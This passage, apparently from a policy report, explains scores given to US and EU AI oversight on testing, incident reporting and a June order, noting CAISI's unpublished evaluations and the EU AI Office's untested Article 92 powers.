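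The American testing score is uncertain because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, though it has done many evaluations, including a quick one of GPT-5.6. Federal officials have no general right to incident reports, so the 1 for incident reporting reflects California's law. The June order easily met the 24-hour target but gets only a 1 because it probably went beyond the law and officials showed little evidence for it. A reader who cares only about speed would give it a 2.

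Of the three, the EU has the best legal powers and the least evidence that they work. The AI Office apparently learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post, and it hasn't announced any evaluations of its own. But the EU is the easiest to improve, because one good evaluation under Article 92 would raise its testing score.
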